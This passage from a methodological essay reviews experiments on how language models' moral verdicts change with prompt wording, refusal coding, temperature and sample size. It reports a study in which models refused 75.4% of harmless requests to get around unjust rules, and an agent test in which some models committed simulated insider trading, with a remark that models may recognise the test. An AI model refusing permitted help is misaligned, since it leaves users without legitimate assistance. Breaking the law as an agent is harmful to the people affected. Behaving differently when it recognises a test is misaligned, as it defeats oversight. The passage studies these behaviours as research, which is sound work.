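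One of his laboratory's studies suggests how post-training can separate the two. The researchers wrote requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, where helping would harm nobody, along with control cases where refusing would be right. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Lazar attributes this to post-training rather than to a limit on what the models can understand. If so, the capacity to tell a bad rule from a good one is present in the weights but makes little difference to what the assistant does. The same could hold for sacrificial dilemmas. A model that endorses diverting the trolley when asked in a chat might, if it controlled a real railway switch, leave it alone and wait for a human controller.

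## Experiments that reword the dilemma

To test how far a model's verdict generalizes, a researcher can change only the wording of the dilemma and keep the weights and the wrapper fixed. The experiment costs little because it requires only an API account, and it has already changed how one striking result should be interpreted.

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether Greene's theory that slower reasoning favours utilitarian answers in people also holds for language models. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a "reasoning model" that OpenAI trained to work through a problem before replying. They sent each model this question 1,000 times through the API, with default settings: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They also asked for a bare yes or no and, to check that the model had understood the case, the number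 of people who would die. In a second prompt, they named the footbridge dilemma and asked, "Should I push the person off the bridge?"

In the lever case, GPT-4o answered "yes" in 41.5% of its replies and "no" in 30.7%, and avoided a choice in the rest. o1-mini answered "yes" in 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered "yes" and answered "no" in 89.0% of replies. o1-mini answered "yes" in 40.1%, answered "no" in 19.4%, and refused in 33.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues took this as clear evidence of a systematic shift in ethical stance. They wondered whether a more logical model is more receptive to counting lives than to respecting rights, which are harder to calculate with. They noted that they had not tested whether varying the prompts changed the answers.

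### Four models and four wordings

Himmelreich varied the prompts in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without reasoning training, and the same version of GPT-4o as before. He first repeated the original prompts, again with 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma.

The overall pattern appeared again. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 30.3% of replies, o3 in 87.2% and o3-mini in all of them. But GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" in 99.2%, so a model doesn't need reasoning training to give the utilitarian answer. In the footbridge case, no model answered "yes" in much more than a tenth of replies. The reasoning models mostly refused, o3-mini in 88.5% of replies and o3 in 52.4%.

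He then tried four wordings, sending each model 100 requests per wording. The first was the original. The second asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", in case models favour whichever option comes first. The third described the scenario in full instead of naming it, but still asked "Should I pull the lever?" The fourth named the dilemma and asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, instead of asking for advice. The footbridge versions followed the same plan. Each cell below gives the percentages of "yes", "no" and non-answers, in that order. A non-answer is either a refusal or a reply that discusses the dilemma without choosing.

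**Switch case: should the lever be pulled?**

| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |

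**Footbridge case: should the person be pushed?**

| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

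With 100 replies per cell, the margin of error can reach 10 percentage points, so the difference between 86% and 94% for o3 means little. GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% or 100% is far too large to be noise. Himmelreich concludes that all four models converge on the utilitarian answer to the switch case once the wording no longer skews their replies, and that reasoning makes the answers more consistent rather than more utilitarian.

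His supplementary results make the convergence look less complete. He tried three further wordings of the switch case, one of which asked "Should you pull the lever?" instead of "Should I". This change eliminated nearly all of GPT-4o's original non-answers, but the model answered "no" in 59 replies and "yes" in only 38. The other three models each answered "yes" in at least 96 replies. Perhaps GPT-4o interpreted "you" as referring to itself, and its "no" replies meant that an AI system should leave the lever alone, but nobody has tested this.

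Another of the extra wordings asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and explained that "Yes" now meant leaving it. The two reasoning models handled the reversal correctly and never chose "Yes", but GPT-4o-mini still answered "Yes" in 91 replies. This may be a yes–no bias like the one Cheung and colleagues found in several language models. It also makes the model's 92% on the footbridge harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit the philosophical position that a push is permissible but nobody ought to do it, but they also fit a tendency to answer "yes" when the question doesn't mention pushing anyone too bluntly.

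The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed the push in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while the other two models never endorsed it. But when asked whether the push is permissible, o3 endorsed it in only 9% of replies. Anything a person ought to do is also permissible, so a respondent with a settled view should call the push permissible at least as often as it says somebody ought to push. The switch to asking about permissibility may not explain the whole drop, because the "permissible" prompt also named the dilemma instead of describing it. The experiment didn't include a prompt that described either dilemma and asked about permissibility, so we can't tell which change mattered.

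### Replies that do not choose

Most of the variation in GPT-4o's answers to the lever comes from non-answers. Under the original wording, 14 replies in 100 said "yes", 17 said "no" and 69 said neither. A reader who sees only the 14% will probably picture a model that rejects the sacrifice. Leaving out the non-answers gives a different number:

14 / (14 + 17) ≈ 45%

So the model was about evenly split when it chose at all. Neither figure shows a deontological commitment, which would require mostly "no" replies, because only 17% of replies said "no". The 69 missing verdicts could have gone either way, so with this prompt alone, the utilitarian share could be anywhere from 14%, if all of them were "no", to 83%, if all were "yes".

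Dropping the non-answers is risky because the remaining replies may not represent the rest. When Pfeffer and colleagues left the refusals out of one chart, o1-mini's "yes" rate on the footbridge rose from 40% to 60%. The new wordings show the problem in o3's replies. Under the original footbridge prompt, o3 refused 55 times in 100, said "yes" 5 times and said "no" 40 times. Describing the case cut the refusals to 30 and raised "yes" to 43, while asking about permissibility cut the refusals to 3 and raised "no" to 88. If o3 had one fixed verdict behind its refusals, both changes should have revealed the same one.

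Deciding what counts as a non-answer also takes judgment. GPT-4o often apologised, declined to answer yes or no, and then discussed the dilemma for several sentences. Himmelreich followed the earlier study and counted these replies as engagement without a choice, so 13.7% of the 1,000 replies in his first round counted as refusals. Under a stricter rule that counted any reply with an apology or other refusal phrase, the figure was 43.6%. The "yes" and "no" rates were the same under both rules. Formatting can also affect the count. o3's replies used curly apostrophes, which Himmelreich converted before searching for phrases like "I can't". Otherwise, the search would have missed such phrases in 134 replies. In the earlier study's data, o1-mini sometimes treated the footbridge question as a real emergency and gave the user mental health contacts. Himmelreich counted these replies as refusals.

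Longer replies are even harder to classify. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists 31 replies about the trolley problem from a small open model made by Meta. One reply said that diverting the trolley would be justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" but never adopted that perspective, so it is coded as a borderline non-answer. Another ended by saying that no answer is right, but it is coded as a choice because it recommended detonating a charge to divert the trolley. A program that searched for "no right answer" would have grouped the two together.

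### Whether a refusal is a moral judgment

Himmelreich holds that GPT-4o's failure to answer is safety behavior and not evidence of its moral stance. One objection is that declining can itself be a moral act. A doctor who won't tell a family whether to switch off a ventilator may be acting on a firm view about whose decision it is. Pfeffer and colleagues allow that withholding a clear answer may acknowledge that a case is ambiguous, but they treat outright refusals separately. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes refusals as embedding moral judgments, which reflect values that developers programmed or models learned.

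He gives two replies. The first is that GPT-4o discusses the dilemma at length even after declining. The second is that it declined at different rates on two dates, although the prompt was the same. Neither reply settles the matter. The doctor might also discuss the options for an hour and still refuse to choose. The change in rate suggests that something besides the weights affects how often refusals occur, but it does not show what a refusal expresses.

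His own wordings supply a better argument. The described version still asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. A rule against giving life-and-death advice should apply more strongly to a vivid emergency than to a textbook problem mentioned by name, so such a rule probably didn't stop GPT-4o from answering the original prompt. The same comparison counts against his suggestion that the advisory phrasing triggered the refusals, since the described version kept that phrasing and was never refused. The refusals seem to have come from the phrasing combined with the bare name. In some replies, GPT-4o asked which version of the trolley problem the user meant, which looks more like a request for information than a moral stance.

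The wording of a refusal can also help show whether it rests on a norm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the company's rules, or the wrongness of the act. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons. GPT-4o's shortest trolley refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that", belong in the group with no reason given, so if they do rest on a norm, the model hasn't stated it.

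A model's refusal can also be inconsistent with the moral reasoning that accompanies it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the full report of the study of unjust rules from Lazar's laboratory, covered 18 model configurations, which refused 75.4% of requests to get around rules that did not deserve obedience. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with the reasons against the rule, but they declined to help regardless. Inferring the models' view of the rules from their refusals would therefore often have been a mistake.

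A non-answer to the trolley problem is probably weak evidence that a model is morally torn. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people and models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and offered a coin flip as a third option. People chose the coin fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Changing the third option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. This is a different dilemma, but the results suggest that models seldom choose indecision when a question offers it openly.

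On balance, Himmelreich's conclusion holds for the question he asked. A refusal may well express a norm, but it would be one about what an assistant should say to users. A model could follow that norm strictly and still favour saving either the five or the one. Studies should report refusals separately and not count them for either side.

### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich discovered by accident that GPT-4o's "yes" rate had fallen from 30% to 14%. He collected the 1,000 original replies on March 5 and used the same prompt again, with the same default settings, in the wording experiment on March 14. If the true rate had still been 30%, a sample of 100 would contain 14 or fewer "yes" answers less than once in a thousand tries. The rate was stable on March 5, staying between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session.

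He suspects the serving layer, meaning the safety filters and other software around the weights. The API showed the same model version for both sessions, so new weights are an unlikely explanation.

Most of the fall in "yes" replies came from a rise in non-answers, from 49% to 69%. Among the replies that did choose, "yes" made up 59% on the first date and 45% on the second, but only 31 replies chose on the second date, too few to show that the balance moved. Non-answers also explain most of the gap between his first session and the earlier study. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% "yes" with the same version of GPT-4o, but 57% among replies that chose, close to his 59%. Over more than a year, how often the model chose an answer changed much more clearly than the verdicts it gave.

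The footbridge results are harder to explain by a stricter filter. GPT-4o answered "no" to the push in 96% of replies on the first date and 97% on the second, and o3-mini's refusals stayed between 86% and 89%. A tighter filter on violent content would probably affect the push at least as much as the lever. A small change elsewhere in the serving software might matter most where a model is close to switching between answering and declining, as GPT-4o was on the one prompt where its result changed. This is a guess, but it would explain why the other results stayed about the same.

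Other researchers have also seen refusals change over time. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues during the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The results don't show whether OpenAI changed the weights or a filter, but they make it less plausible that the trolley shift was a freak event.

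### Labels and layout

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested changes in wording that carry no moral content, whereas the experiments described so far changed what the question asked or how much it explained. It used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups. An earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto reported that most language models, like most people, prefer to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

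Oh and Demberg repeated that study with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 50,000 scenarios and got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

The apparent moral profile came from a habit of picking one label. The original software had not distributed the groups evenly between the two options. Where the groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. A program that always picked Case 1 would have spared the larger group 75% of the time and appeared utilitarian. It would also have spared pets over humans about 75% of the time.

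They rebuilt the scenarios with an even distribution and tested four open models with 16 prompts each, pairing eight layouts with two sets of labels. The layouts swapped the order of the options, separated the parts of the prompt with different symbols, or turned an instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer under all 16 prompts in 12.6% of scenarios. The other three did so in between 0% and 1.3% of scenarios.

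These figures are poor, but requiring the same answer to all 16 prompts is a severe test. Random answers would pass it about three times in 100,000. A finer analysis used scenarios in which the two groups differed in only one respect, and counted an answer as changed unless the model gave the same answer to all three prompts. Random answers would fail that test 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed it 70% of the time when the groups differed in gender, so it had hardly any stable preference based on gender. It failed only 22% of the time when the groups differed in number and 16% when one group consisted of pets.

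Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about such dilemmas. Their results seem to support a narrower conclusion, that the largest model fairly consistently preferred saving more lives and saving humans over pets, but was consistent in little else. In a control experiment where one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, but it was right under every prompt in only 65% of scenarios. Some of the inconsistency on the dilemmas must therefore come from trouble with odd layouts.

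The researchers also affected the results by discarding every reply that did not pick an option. They left out Llama 2 13B altogether because it nearly always replied that it could not choose, even though they think a model that can't judge such cases reliably should ideally decline to answer.

### Everyday quarrels

Trolley problems and runaway cars are stylised, and models have seen many discussions of them in training. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 real quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each post in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. A verdict could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or withhold judgment. Two reviewers checked 100 of the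 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and point-of-view edits changed 24.3%. One point-of-view edit kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and asked "Am I at fault?", and the other told the story about "the main person".

Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so these rates need a baseline. When the researchers ran each original post three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases, averaged across models. They conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond this random variation. The baseline is probably slightly too high, because three runs have more chances to differ from one another than one edited version has to differ from the majority verdict. For GPT-4.1, however, the baseline was only 3.9%, while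 surface edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, so trivial details may have had a small real effect on that model. The effect of point of view is well above the baseline for every model.

Retelling a post in the third person is a bigger change than giving it a new label, and it might reasonably affect a verdict. A narrator who asks "am I the asshole?" shows some willingness to accept blame, and the neutral version removes that sign. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which gives her anxiety, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. That rewrite belonged to a separate set of edits designed to sway the verdict. It was meant to help the narrator, though a human reader might also think less of him for it.

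Changing the order of the reply, unlike the other changes, adds nothing to the story. The main experiment asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 unedited posts, ranging from 13% for Claude to 30% for Qwen. The models also split the blame more often when they explained first. A language model produces text in sequence, so an explanation that comes first becomes part of the input for the verdict, while one that comes afterward can only justify a verdict already given.

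van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe choices of this kind as the main source of instability, but the rates are not directly comparable. For the experiment on order they drew equal numbers of posts from four verdicts. In the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained more borderline quarrels, which would raise the rate of change under any rewording.

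When the researchers gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, 21% of replies to the unedited posts gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less in two versions that demanded one. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The exact figures for the story-only version are uncertain because another model had to infer the verdicts from free text, and human coders doing the same task agreed only moderately. Still, someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot without asking for a ruling may mostly get sympathy and practical advice from a model that would have blamed them if given a multiple-choice question.

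Reasoning models were not much better. Four of them, including o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in this part of the study. In Himmelreich's data, o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever under every wording. That consistency may be due more to the switch case, on which most people and most models agree, than to any general effect of reasoning on moral judgment.

### Keeping to one theory

A model can also be inconsistent in the reasons it gives. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four scenarios and framed each in three ways, using the language of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, the theory that judges acts by the character they express. They wrote three versions of each combination and gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With help from Gemini and human annotators,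 they translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. They then looked for contradictions between replies to the three versions.

The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from the deontological versions of a single scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia who has forgotten that her husband is dead. Three versions give three pairs of replies per model, and seven of the nine pairs from the three models were contradictory. The results for individual models add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108 across the whole experiment, or about 18%. Seven of the twelve combinations of scenario and theory produced at most one contradictory pair.

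Some of the contradictions are also debatable. One version of the dementia prompt said that lying violates a universal duty and asked whether this was morally correct. Another said that telling the truth puts a rule before the duty to protect her and asked the same thing, so the two questions were about opposite acts. Llama's replies were similar in substance, since both called the situation complex and treated a comforting lie as possibly compassionate. Nokhiz and colleagues found them in conflict because moral correctness depended on motives and consequences in one reply, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Many people would say both in one conversation without noticing a problem. The method might catch real incoherence in a larger study, but these results are weak evidence that models reverse their verdicts.

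### The range of a tendency and the source of a refusal

Testing a model on several wordings of a dilemma gives a range of rates. Across the four main wordings, GPT-4o endorsed the push in none of 400 replies, which supports a claim about this model and this dilemma under the bare API. For o3-mini, the rate ranged from 2% to 71%, so no single number describes its view of the push. Adding wordings can widen a range but never narrow it. On the switch case, GPT-4o answered "no" in at most 17% of replies to any of the four main wordings, but in 59% of replies to the question worded with "you". Researchers therefore need to choose their wordings before they see the results, and to include some that they expect to change the answer.

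Rewording is much less useful for finding out where a refusal comes from, because every layer of the product receives the new wording. For example, a product might refuse questions that mention pushing somebody off a bridge because a filter blocks them or because post-training taught the model to decline them. In either case, the refusals may disappear when the question asks whether an act is permissible, and the user would see the same change.

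The form of a refusal sometimes indicates whether the model or a safety filter produced it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about 2% of requests returned an error showing that a filter had blocked them before the model could reply. In Himmelreich's first session, 436 replies contained refusal language. In 299 of these, GPT-4o apologised and then discussed the trolley problem at length. These almost certainly came from the model, since a filter that only blocks text would not generate a long discussion. The other 137 were a sentence or so long and could have come from either the model or a filter.

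## Experiments that vary temperature and repeat the question

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. It computes these probabilities from the scores that the model's weights produce for the possible next pieces. Temperature affects how the software converts scores to probabilities, so an experiment can vary temperature alone while keeping the weights and the question fixed.

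### From scores to answers

The usual conversion is a function called the softmax. If z_i is the score of option i and T is the temperature, then:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the only options are "yes" and "no", and the score of "yes" is higher by a gap g. The formula then reduces to:

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

| Score gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
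|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a gap of 1, the model leans slightly toward "yes" but would still answer "no" more than a quarter of the time at temperature 1. If a company ran the same weights at temperature 0.1 in its chat product, practically every user would get "yes" and might reasonably conclude that the assistant was firmly convinced. With a gap of 4, the answer is nearly always "yes" even at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. An auditor who can't see a chat product's temperature can at best try several API settings, as Wang and colleagues did.

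Under the formula, the log-odds of "yes" equal g / T. Temperature therefore scales a leaning, whereas the wrapper in the simple latent model described earlier adds a fixed amount to it. A researcher can undo the scaling for one-word answers at a known temperature. For example, a "yes" rate of 88% at temperature 0.5 implies a gap of 1, which gives a rate of 73% at temperature 1. This stops working at temperatures close to zero, because almost any gap gives 100%.

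### Measuring a leaning by repetition

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) set out a method that later work still builds on. It presented 28 models with 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, was clearly better, while in the other 680, such as whether to tell a white lie, neither action was clearly better.

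Each scenario came in six question forms. The model had to choose between A and B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say whether it preferred one action to the other, and each version appeared with the actions in both orders. The researchers collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They estimated the probability of an action under each form from its share of the replies, then averaged over the forms. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

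H = −Σ p log₂ p

An even split between two actions has an entropy of 1, an 80–20 split has about 0.7, and a model that always gives the same answer has 0.

Averaging over question forms, like averaging over wrappers, can hide differences that the entropy within each form reveals. A model that picks each of two actions half the time under every form has an entropy of 1 within each form. A model that always picks the first action under three forms and the second under the other three has the same average, but an entropy of 0 within each form. Scherrer and colleagues ran their survey at temperature 1 because this leaves the model's probabilities undistorted. When they reran part of it at temperature 0, the overall pattern of choices was similar, but the entropy within each form fell to zero, so they could no longer tell which models would vary their answers to the same form.

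Most of the models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. But several large commercial models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, favored one action by about 80–20 on average even in the ambiguous cases. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 leaned strongly toward refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had given the models leanings that carried over to hard cases, but the survey could not test this.

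They instructed the models not to decline, excluded invalid replies, and recorded a probability of 50% wherever a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under a given form. A model that refused consistently would therefore have looked uncertain. They also collected only ten replies per form. If seven of them favor an action, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the method is better suited to estimating averages over hundreds of scenarios than to judging any single one.

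Some APIs now return the probabilities of the most likely next pieces of text, which makes much of the repetition unnecessary. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate moral statements and considerations from 0 to 5 while playing one of 100 characters. For five OpenAI models, they read the probability of each digit and used the softmax formula to calculate the probabilities at other temperatures. They checked the calculation on the smaller models by asking each question 50 times at three temperatures, and the results agreed well.

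Costa and colleagues also define a model's "moral robustness" as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of its repeated ratings. At a temperature of 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 and Grok 4 about 3.3, which correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.01 and 0.3 points. The measure rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so a robustness score means little unless the temperature is stated. The order of the five OpenAI models, at least, stayed the same at every temperature they examined.

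### Large effects and small ones

Libert and colleagues ran seven models through a published test in which a simulated trading agent can commit insider trading. They used eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 replies at each. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of replies at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, a 48-point increase, but less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate went from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small's stayed between 59% and 76%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law at any temperature.

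Under the formula, the rarer of two options in a single draw becomes steadily more common as the temperature rises, up to a limit of 50%, so its rate cannot peak at 0.6 and then decline. But an agent's decision usually comes at the end of a longer text, and temperature affects every piece of that text. A different word early on can lead to different reasoning and then to a different act. DeepSeek therefore has no single "score gap" for insider trading, and nobody could have calculated DeepSeek's rate of insider trading at 0.6 from its rate at 0.

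The three models that never broke the law behaved as the formula predicts for a very large gap. Varying the temperature can't show why the gap is large. Libert and colleagues note that these models may robustly avoid insider trading, or may have learned during training to recognize this published test.

Large gaps probably also explain why other studies find that sampling hardly matters. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five recent models, three times in each configuration. In every configuration, the yes-or-no verdict varied across the three replies in at most seven scenarios. Without extended reasoning, the five models' usual verdicts agreed in 79 scenarios, which suggests that most of the cases were easy for them. The theory the models named as the basis for their verdict was less stable, varying in 4 to 22 scenarios.

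However, asking a question three times can miss a lot of variation. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time will give the same answer all three times in about half of such tests.

The choice of statistic can also hide variation. O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025), in *The Morality of Probability*, had six models score the possible outcomes of 18 dilemmas, each told at three lengths, and ran the set ten times without varying the temperature. They report a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.98 for every model and conclude that the scores are robust to sampling. But alpha describes the reliability of all ten runs combined. An alpha of 0.98 over ten runs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between one run and another, which is high but leaves room for different answers. When the models ranked the outcomes, agreement between runs was also much lower in some scenarios than others.

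Temperature can change a model's answers to individual questions without changing its average over many. *EMNLP* (2025), which tests models in the role of teachers, reports that temperature "plays a minor role" in their moral development scores. In the same study, some models produced harmful content less often as the temperature rose, and a few changed erratically. A finding of "almost no effect" on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about a dilemma on which the model is almost evenly split between answers.

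### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so if the scores never changed, 300 identical requests would produce 300 identical replies, and any rate would be 0% or 100%. Libert and colleagues found rates between 0% and 100% for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral at temperature 0. Madur also saw some verdicts change at that temperature.

The scores can change slightly because computers round. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and Agentic AI Wiki's *Generation & Sampling* explains that the contents of each batch can affect the order of such additions. This matters only when two options are almost tied. A one-word answer with a gap of 4 won't change, but a long reply contains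 many choices, and a near-tie in any of them can change the rest of the text. The company may also update the model or its software without changing the model's name. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an unofficial guide for developers, Anthropic states that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

Libert and colleagues also repeated whole runs of 300 replies six times at a fixed temperature. The rates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. If that figure is the gap between the highest and lowest run, chance alone would produce most of it, since six runs of 300 typically span about 7 points when the true rate is 50%. Surprisingly, lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation, although many researchers assume that a single run is enough at low temperatures.

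### Models with a fixed temperature

Researchers can no longer vary the temperature of many current models. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets it to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only value that the earlier Fable 5 accepts. A developer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried 0.1 on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and got an error message that only the default of 1 was supported.

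These models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers probably fix the temperature partly because they trained and tested this reasoning under particular sampling settings. They may also want to protect watermarks. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's hidden watermark if the request changes the sampling settings.

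A fixed temperature of 1 suits the method of Scherrer and colleagues, who wanted undistorted probabilities, but it prevents researchers from testing how a verdict would change in a product that uses another temperature. They could also miss the restriction, because OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher could test eleven temperatures and report that the results did not change, when every reply came from the same temperature. This may have happened with GPT-5 in the insider-trading test, if GPT-5 has the same restriction as GPT-5 nano. GPT-5's record of no violations would still hold for the default temperature.

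On many of these models, developers can instead set how much the model reasons. Madur compared answers with and without extended reasoning and found that the majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Part of that change is probably noise, since identical requests produced different verdicts in up to 7% of scenarios. The setting also isn't comparable between companies, since with light reasoning on, Claude used an average of 33 tokens (short pieces of text) per question and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

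### How many replies a claim needs

Each reply to a fixed prompt is like a toss of a weighted coin. For n replies and a true rate p that is not too close to 0 or 1, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so halving it takes four times as many. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with a variant of the formula that also works near 0% and 100%.

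| Observed rate of "yes" | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 47% to 53% |
| 95% | 89% to 98% | 93% to 96% |
| 0% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 0.4% |

If a researcher claims that a model endorses pulling the switch at least 90% of the time under a given prompt, a 95% "yes" rate supports the claim when it comes from 1,000 replies but leaves it open when it comes from 100. Comparing two rates takes more replies than estimating one. With 100 replies in each of two conditions, the margin of error for the difference can reach 14 percentage points, and with 1,000 in each it can still be about 4. One reply per condition shows very little. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* reports a small test of 17 prompts at six temperatures, with one reply per prompt at each temperature, and rightly notes that the similar results do not prove temperature has no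 effect.

All these intervals concern one model's answers to one prompt. A thousand replies from GPT-4o are closer to one person answering the same question a thousand times than to a thousand subjects, and they don't show how other models would answer. Pfeffer and colleagues had 1,000 replies per model for each dilemma, but they based a claim about reasoning models in general on two models, so Himmelreich's result for GPT-4o-mini was enough to undermine it.

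Sampling many wordings also gives a better estimate of a model's average rate than repeating one wording. Suppose a model's true rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher who collects 1,000 replies to one wording knows the rate for that wording very precisely, but using it to estimate the average over wordings gives a standard error of about 20 points. Collecting the same number of replies as 20 for each of 50 wordings reduces the error to about 3 points. Spreading the requests over several days helps for a similar reason, since replies from one afternoon all share the state of the company's servers at that time, and Himmelreich's result for GPT-4o changed within nine days.

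## Experiments that change the instructions around the model

Instructions, unlike temperature, can reverse a model's one-word verdict. The clearest demonstration is Lyu and colleagues' pair of GPT-4o chatbots, one deontological and one utilitarian. Both ran at a temperature of 1, yet each reliably answered in line with its assigned principles.

The researchers tested whether such chatbots change their users' moral judgments. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. Process dissociation gave each person separate scores for concern about outcomes (U) and reluctance to harm (D).

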